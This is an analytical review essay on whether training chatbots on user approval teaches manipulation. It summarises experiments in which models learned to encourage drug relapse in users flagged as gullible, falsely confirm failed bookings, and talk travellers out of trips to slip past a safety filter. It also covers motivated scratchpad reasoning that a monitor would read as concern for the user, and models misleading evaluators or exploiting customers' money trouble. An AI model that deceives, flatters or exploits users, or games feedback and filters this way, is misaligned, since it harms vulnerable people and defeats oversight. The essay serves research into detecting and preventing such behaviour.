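These results depend on every user rewarding the bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than encouragement to relapse. But a model can get more approval by adapting its style to each user.

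Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs-up when the assistant encourages a harmful act and a thumbs-down when it urges caution, while the other 98% do the reverse. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, an assistant that always urges caution scores 0.98 on average, and one that always encourages the act scores 0.02. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards scores 1.00.

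Even a gain of 0.02 can affect what the model learns, because in the tilting formula from the first section, the probability of a reply depends on the rewards of the possible replies to that same prompt, not on how many other users send different prompts. Some users' messages clearly show that they are gameable, meaning that harmful means can get them to give positive feedback. If the starting model encourages such a user once in a thousand replies and β is 0.1, the formula puts encouragement at 96% after training, whether such users make up 2% of the population or half of it. Their share affects only how many examples training has to learn from. Williams and colleagues make the same point in their online summary of the paper, where they note that a model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

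To test this, the researchers gave the therapy model notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that everyone else was independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm among them while treating the others properly. It was about as harmful to the gameable users as when they made up a much larger share.

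The notes made it almost obvious which users to target, so the researchers tried subtler cues and made half of the users gameable. In one version, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the bad behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. One possible reason is that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. Without notes, and with opening messages that revealed little about the user, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed after two.

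In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. On the simple scoring above, this behavior scores 0.78 when half the users are gameable, compared with 0.50 for always cautioning. If only 2% were gameable, it would score 0.80, compared with 0.98 for always cautioning. With a 2% minority, encouraging users who show a particular cue raises the score only if that cue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The model therefore needs clear markers to target rare users, and a memory feature or a long personal conversation can supply them.

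This is also why Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit than users. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users both reveal personal details and rate the replies, so the model can learn to tailor its tricks to those details.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

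A developer might try to keep training on user feedback but prevent the harm by mixing safety examples into every round. The researchers tested this with two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had compared pairs of replies. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the safety examples did little overall, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This is consistent with how the training works, since general examples of good behaviour don't change which reply a gameable user rewards.

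The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini filter the conversations before each update, removing those it judged harmful. The researchers tested filters based on a plain instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better versions did not add up when they were combined.

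In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter let these replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. A traveller would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but one who was persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the booking had failed.

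Filtering failed for a different reason in therapy conversations. The filter recognised and removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still became harmful. Invented ratings can illustrate the explanation that Williams and colleagues offer. Suppose a user who wants a drink rates a firm warning 4, a sympathetic reply that barely mentions the risk 6, and encouragement to drink 9. The filter deletes the encouragement. In the remaining data, the sympathetic reply still outscores the warning, so training makes the model less cautious, and nothing in the data marks where to stop. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from a dataset is not enough to prevent harmful behaviour when slightly worse replies consistently outscore slightly better ones.

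The same judge was more useful for checking finished replies. It could block most harmful replies in therapy conversations and on political questions before a user saw them, but not the subtler nudging in the other two settings.

Standard tests barely detected this behavior. The researchers ran two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues, along with a test that counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy model still encouraged harm, so a developer who relied on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy worked. The test prompts contain no gameable users, and the model behaves well when it doesn't detect one. In a discussion below the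 online summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding the telltale character notes to the test prompts would make the scores much worse.

### How the models justified the harm

Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model, trained with 10% gameable users and no written reasoning, to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. In one test, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days feared that exhaustion would make him lose his job. The researchers gave the model the same message twice and changed only the notes on his character. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model planned to warn him about relapse. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, it planned to validate him and told him to take the drug.

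In the scratchpad, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave openly harmful motives. In another test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model's reasoning was that the doctors were wrong, and it recommended the drug. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, the same model answered that it never is. The researchers call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL is reinforcement learning, by analogy with people who find reasons for what they already want to do.

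The traces are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate users. The researchers got detailed reasoning only by using an extreme prompt that told the model to keep asking why it held each goal, and earlier work has found that written reasoning can be an inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer. In the restaurant owner's case, the model wrote that it must validate him "to keep him coming back to therapy". Training had rewarded only the rating of a single reply, never return visits, so this motive looks more like a plausible story than a report of what the model had learned. The practical worry remains that a monitor reading such a scratchpad would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

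### Are the simulated users a fair test?

The results hold for more than one model. Google's Gemma-2 models, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, even though the researchers had tuned these models' training less carefully.

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed simulations that reward harmful behaviour. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, taking up a risky habit reliably leads to a good time and better ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that both are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. They also cite the 2% result, arguing that if a small minority of users is enough for manipulation to emerge, the simulation has to be realistic only for that minority. They think such a minority is likely to exist because some people prefer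 validation, some give ratings before the harm occurs, and users can't see everything an assistant did. Some users may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

The reply answers part of the objection. If a booking tool failed 1% of the time, a lie would still earn a better rating than the truth in some conversations, and by the per-prompt argument, training would favour lying in those conversations. But the model would have fewer such examples to learn from.

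Real feedback is also sparser and less consistent. In the simulation, one conversation in eight received a thumbs rating, whereas users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. A large product can make up for this with volume. If 2% of the 100,000 hearted replies in Meta's training set had come from gameable users, that would be 2,000 examples. Inconsistency is harder to make up for. The simulated user is a single language model applying the same instructions every time, while real people click for many different reasons. Nobody knows how much that noise would reduce the manipulation a model learns.

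The experiment also leaves long conversations largely untested, because its settings reward one or two turns. Exploratory runs with up to 10 steps were unstable and were not significantly more harmful than the short ones. The researchers blame their training method, so the runs are not evidence for or against the theory that longer horizons make manipulation more rewarding.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a later comparison of models' conversations with people and with simulated users, suggests that simulated users would be a poor guide there anyway. The simulated users were highly sycophantic towards the model from their first response and became more so, while people's sycophancy changed only gently. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn, but with people, each side's sycophancy increased the other's. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate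 the danger, because these users are too easy to win over at the start, and still miss mutual escalation between a model and a real person. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project that trains simulated users to help train assistants, reports that nobody has tested whether its results carry over to people, and warns that simulators from different model families may share biases.

### Did feedback training mislead real evaluators?

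Williams and colleagues did not study real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such models would be costly and raise ethical problems. For evidence about people, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) and called its results "likely a conservative estimate" of what user feedback would do. That paper covers paid evaluators and factual and programming errors, so it is about convincing people of wrong answers rather than exploiting their weaknesses.

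Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and the other from general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

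| | Questions, reward from similar answers | Questions, reward from chat preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers accepted as correct | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the evaluators thought of. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before, so they had not become lazier.

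The human results are real, but it is now doubtful that ordinary training produced them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code. During training, the question-answering model saw only the opening of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. The question-answering model therefore mostly could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so sounding convincing was nearly the only way to raise the score.

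When they supplied the full passages, moved to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy and reward both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. With the new model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but changing the model or prompt was enough to remove the original pattern.

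The forum version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies with limited computing power also shorten their inputs. They never rewarded deception as such, and they stand by their claim that it was unintended. Each side has a point, since hurried judges who can't check the source are common, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

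Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with chat preferences and did not repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task and would be somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of the effect in that task. It therefore seems fair to disregard the size of the question-answering results and treat the programming result as neither refuted nor confirmed.

Carroll co-led the 2024 manipulation experiment and also co-wrote this critique, which weakens the human evidence that the experiment relied on. He and his co-authors still hold that training on *user* feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production. Their corrected run suggests that the incentive depends on whether the model can succeed honestly. Honest answers received more reward when the model could find the truth and the judge could check it, but misleading was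 rewarded when the model had no honest way to succeed. The booking experiment always puts the model in that second position, because its tool always fails.

### Newer models and real products

Later work has looked at separate parts of the 2024 finding, including whether current models will use a person's weakness at all. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as company customer assistants, each with a hidden goal of selling the option it would not have recommended by itself. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 samples without the hidden goal, but when given the goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

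Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's disclosed distress or money trouble to push it. To measure the effect of each vulnerability, the researchers compared each vulnerable customer with one who stated the opposite. Among the nine open models, money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points and distress by 6.7. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they didn't understand the matter were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew it well.

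In this study, an instruction produced the behaviour without any feedback training. The study shows that many models already have the skill that a reward for approval would need to reinforce, and that at least one recent model hardly displays it under this kind of instruction. The results also matter for filtering, because general-purpose language models averaged at most 62% accuracy (chance is 50%) when asked to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. Detectors trained for this task reached 79%, but did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data.

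An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues describe, suggests that people may not mark down an assistant that manipulates them, so their ratings may not discourage manipulation. GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and those people still rated the advisers as helpful.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports the finding that a small amount of feedback can teach a model something specific. Users who could only rate replies needed just a little malicious feedback to make a model give other people false information. However, an attacker chooses ratings to teach one lesson, while vulnerable users would teach it only by accident.

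Evidence from products with real users still points mainly to cruder effects than manipulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots in production, reports that models predicting thumbs-ups and continued conversation agreed well with the team's main reward model but were unsuitable as direct training rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the signal favoured flattery, much as hearts favoured farewells at Meta. Users also skipped the thumbs-up on clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The share of positive ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict ratings well from the type of use alone, regardless of the reply's quality. After a failed experiment, the team kept these signals only as one of several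 scores for ranking candidate replies.

Some chatbots have encouraged vulnerable people to do extreme harm, though it is uncertain whether training on user feedback was the cause. Williams and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best-known incidents, including those involving a man who wanted to kill the Queen and another who died by suicide, had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought that such training could have produced the chatbot's behaviour in the suicide case. But these apps may also attract more isolated users or have weaker safeguards, and nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without the feedback training.

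Company reports don't mention targeted manipulation, but this is only mildly reassuring because the usual measurements wouldn't detect it. An A/B test averages over all users, so a model that served 98% of them well and encouraged the other 2% in their worst plans would probably improve its ratings. The restaurant owner's case suggests checking more directly, by sending a model the same message with different notes about the user and comparing the advice. One of the researchers thought that tests using users' stored memories would be affordable and would catch some of the harmful behaviour, but probably not all.

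## How far do approval and later results come apart for real users?

Training on approval harms users only when they would give a higher rating to the reply that serves them worse. To find out how often that happens, a researcher would randomly vary an assistant's replies, have users rate each one, and follow the same users to see how they fared. Researchers have so far done only parts of this. Anthropic has compared ratings across hundreds of thousands of real conversations, usually without knowing what happened afterwards. Several randomised trials have followed people for weeks, but they mostly compared styles of assistant rather than single replies.

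### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might leave people less in control of their own lives. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could leave her with the false belief that the land is only scrub, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment in her name that misstates her view.

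By this definition, losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after coming to rely on GPS, is not a harm in itself. The definition is closer to reflective endorsement than to a downstream outcome such as savings, because the standard is each person's own values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation created an opening for one of these distortions. A doctor has similar potential influence over patients, because they depend on the doctor for both information and treatment, but a good doctor doesn't misuse it.

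The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but under 1% of those on software, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

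In the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, the assistant often confirmed what the user already believed or claimed certainty about something unknowable, such as what another person was thinking. It seldom invented facts. Users typically asked for the confirmation and then built on it. In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people that ordinary coincidences proved intelligence agencies were following them.

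To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it can't be fully explained by people rating relationship advice more kindly than code.

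This is the most direct evidence from real users that approval can favour replies with a risk of harm, but it doesn't show that the risky part caused the approval. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Some of the difference may come from the other conversations, since people often give a thumbs-down when the assistant refuses or misunderstands them, and an assistant that confidently tells someone what to do hasn't refused. A model trained on thumbs ratings would learn from the association whatever its cause.

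The people who rated conversations also chose to do so, and this group may have changed over the year. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to them. They suggest one possible explanation is that as models improved, people had fewer plain failures to complain about, so a larger share of the feedback came from personal conversations.

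### When users notice the harm

The classifiers looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant had written. In the random sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't go back to the same conversation to say so.

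Among these cases, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. But users who had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

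The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the classifiers used regret as one of the signs of these cases. The figure for value judgements may also rest on few conversations, since the researchers detected no cases of this harm in the random sample of 1.5 million. The split still makes sense, because a user can give a low rating for a message that ended a relationship if the other person replies before the user rates it, while a user who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain and may be grateful to the assistant for revealing it.

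The two harms would therefore need different remedies. Asking for the rating a week later should catch more of the regretted messages, but it would do little about false beliefs unless something had corrected them in the meantime. In the random sample, signs of false belief were about 2.7 times as common as signs of regretted action. That ratio is rough because the two are not equally easy to detect, but it suggests that delaying the rating alone would miss much of the harm.

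### What a reward model made of the same behaviour

Developers can train an assistant without using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and that was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking the assistant to settle a moral question for the user, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment.

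The researchers used the reward model to pick the best reply from increasingly large groups, up to all 32. If it had tended to score disempowering replies higher or lower than others, their share of the picks would have risen or fallen as the groups grew, but that share changed little. For comparison, the researchers also simulated reward models that always picked a disempowering reply or always avoided one where they could.

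So the reward model gave these conversations little or no extra reward, although users apparently liked them. It also did little to penalise them. By the tilting formula in the first section, a behaviour that is neither rewarded nor penalised stays about as common as it was in the starting model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 already produced such replies when the prompts invited them.

This test used artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. The judge was noisy and sometimes treated two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Choosing among 32 replies also optimizes much less strongly than full training, and with Claude 2 the two methods had changed one kind of sycophancy in opposite directions.

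### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

Randomised trials can show how an assistant's style affects people, because each person gets a version at random. The largest of the long trials is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by strengthening or weakening a direction in its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in being close to the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

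The table compares people who used the warm, "relationship-seeking" versions with those who used the cold ones. Participants rated engagement and helpfulness from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
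| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The last two rows combine established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average benefit or harm of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The small lift in mood after each conversation therefore didn't build up into better emotional health, and it faded over the month.

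A developer who compared ratings of first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm versions almost threefold. But the error depends on the question asked. People found the warm versions more engaging but never more helpful, and their ratings of how helpful they were stayed steady all month. Asking whether a reply helped would have given a better forecast here than asking whether it was enjoyable, even though people answered both questions immediately.

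Return visits would have been a worse guide. Over the month, people grew sadder at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions, and felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. A company that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits would count these people as successes.

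These differences are between two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether people would have done better with no AI at all. A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questionnaires a month later, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to this group or the main trial. Within the main trial, emotional conversations were more engaging and likeable at first than political ones, but people assigned to them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people assigned to discuss politics.

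### Three weeks with a flattering one

An assistant can please people by agreeing with them as well as by being warm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults that varied agreement while keeping the instructions on tone the same. One version of GPT-4o supported the user's views, another challenged them, and a third gave several perspectives without taking sides. A fourth group had no AI. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version and compared flattery only with condemnation.

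Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

After each session, people who used the flattering AI felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

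In this randomized trial, approval and a later result moved in opposite directions, and the same people reported both. It is the clearest such finding among these trials, but satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure that the researchers had announced in advance, not one of their main tests. People with the flattering version spent as much time with others as before, felt about as understood by them, and were no worse off in mood and general well-being. The people without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly satisfaction scores can't show whether flattery was worse than using no AI.

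Ibrahim and colleagues think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. With the neutral version, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the flattering version, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. That is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, since people who are unhappy with their friends may also feel understood by a chatbot more easily.

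In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

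An assistant's advice can affect someone's life only if they act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that people count even a tip about a hobby as advice.

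More than 60% of people followed advice even when an AI grader had classed it as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most serious problems acted on the advice they received. But the advice lowered well-being for a while immediately after the conversation, and it brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

This is the opposite of the pattern with flattery. Talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. Judging the advice by how people felt right afterwards would have made it look harmful, although it made no difference to their later well-being. An assistant trained on such reactions might learn to steer people away from difficult subjects.

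The lack of a measured benefit is limited evidence that the conversations didn't help, because a general well-being score can miss the effects of a single conversation. Someone may handle a dispute with a manager much better and still report the same mood two weeks later. The trial also could not show the effects of harmful replies, because Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace them before participants saw them. Without the filter, just under 1% of participants would have received at least one.

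### Assistants that know the user

Giving the assistant personal information changed some of these results. In the British trial, people whose assistant had their personal details were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% versus 73.6%) and later reported higher well-being than the rest. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that giving the AI access to past conversations had no effect on users' emotional or social health, or on how much they liked the AI.

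A five-day trial at Google DeepMind also found that personalisation had little effect on most measures. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant every day about their relationships with other people. The assistant had a memory of earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a control group. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant and found it more useful with each day, and personalisation made no clear difference to either trend.

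Participants in the trial also reported whether they regretted their decisions or what they had shared, which is a little closer to a considered judgement than a rating of the chat. Regret was no higher with a personalised assistant. But participants had little time in five days to see the results of the advice, and the question was partly about privacy.

After the five days, people who used the memory version or the control version felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose assistant had the questionnaire profile did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this is because that assistant felt more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend. No group went without an AI, so something other than the AI could have caused the decline. The trial also didn't measure well-being, so it doesn't show whether the growing closeness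 benefited people.

### An app that people liked and that may have helped

People who enjoy using an AI don't necessarily end up worse off later. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as journaling, walking outdoors or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 American students to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks. Those given the app were supposed to use it twice a week but averaged about three and a half days, and 58% volunteered in written comments that it had improved their well-being.

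By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their resilience and sense of belonging also increased more, and they became less lonely. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably.

The app's design may explain why its results look better than those for warm or flattering chat. It prompts people to do something, often with other people, and doesn't aim to make the conversation itself rewarding. But the evidence is weaker than in the other trials. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and students with an app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Cachia and colleagues also tested many outcomes, and most of the favourable trends only just reached statistical significance, so few would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Two of the researchers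 work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, give a different reason not to assume that pleasing advice is bad advice. They asked people experienced in advising others, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who wrote each reply. The raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular human replies, and the preference grew when they ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit. But the raters predicted that benefit only from reading the replies, and nobody checked whether the advice worked.

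### Where the gap is large, small or unmeasured

The case for a large gap within individual conversations is strongest when someone wants agreement about a personal matter and can't easily discover that the agreement was wrong. The conversations involving false beliefs that Claude users still rated well fit this description. Averaged over everyone in a trial, the later harm from flattery or warmth was small or undetectable, even where the difference in immediate appeal was clear.

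In everyday practical work, the gap between approval and later results is probably small, because a user can often see at once whether a formula runs or a letter says the right thing. The low rate of disempowerment potential in software conversations is consistent with this but doesn't measure the gap. But faults in code can surface months later, and the programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted many incorrect programs.

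Researchers haven't measured most other results that people care about. The trials lasted at most six weeks and mainly recorded how people said they felt, so they don't show whether an assistant's advice left anyone with more money, a better job or the right treatment. Researchers have also rarely linked people's opinions of a particular piece of advice to its consequences, apart from a shopping study that compared immediate ratings with ratings given in hindsight.

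Trials of this size also provide little evidence about the rare conversations that do the most damage. Kirk and colleagues collected about 37,500 ratings, one per conversation. If severe reality distortion were as common there as on Claude.ai, it would have occurred in fewer than 30 of those conversations, spread over five versions of the model.

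## Does rating advice after its consequences remove the reward for misleading?

People who rate advice right after a conversation have to guess how it will turn out, and much of what they know about that comes from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this guess is the weak point of immediate approval, because an assistant can raise its rating by making the outcome look better than it will be. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the consequences and shows them to raters before asking for a rating. It worked well in simulated shops and in a small study with real people, but it removes the reward only for misleading claims that the rater later sees tested.

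### The forecast inside a rating

Most advice is valuable because of what people do with it. A customer who has just asked a chatbot which television to buy can't know yet whether the answer was useful, so she rates it by the television she expects to get. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators often prefer unfinished behaviour because they imagine it ending well, even when it has achieved no more than the alternative so far.

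Liang and colleagues define a value for each kind of rating. In simplified notation, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the facts about the products. Let $U(s,z)$ be how well things go for her if the facts are $s$ and she acts as a person in state $z$ would. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

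The foresight value averages over $b(\cdot \mid z)$, the customer's own beliefs about the facts. The hindsight value averages over $W$, a *world model*'s predictions of what is true and what will happen. The chatbot's reply affects $z$, which appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. In the foresight value, $z$ also determines the beliefs used to score the purchase. A false claim that a television has some feature therefore raises the foresight value as if the feature were real. It can change the hindsight value only by changing what she buys, because $W$ does not depend on the claim.

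This works only if $W$ is independent of what the reply claims. When the world model is a language model, a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the facts, even if the world model is inaccurate, because what it tells the customer can't change the world model's errors.

They also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging too early. If each step of delay multiplies a benefit's weight by $\gamma$ and the rater sees $N$ steps, later events can account for at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference in value between two replies. If benefits lose 1% of their weight per day, a rating after a month could miss up to 73% of that difference, and a rating after a year up to 2.5%. The proof assumes that the rater's preferences stay the same and that the ratings reflect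 them, apart from random error.

### Training a shopping assistant

In the main task, a simulated customer wants a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The shop has three options. The chatbot sees a table with each option's price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else.

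The researchers score the result by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that lacks the essential feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable item costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

In one published example, a customer is choosing among three televisions. A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't listed. A chatbot trained on immediate approval told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight recommended C.

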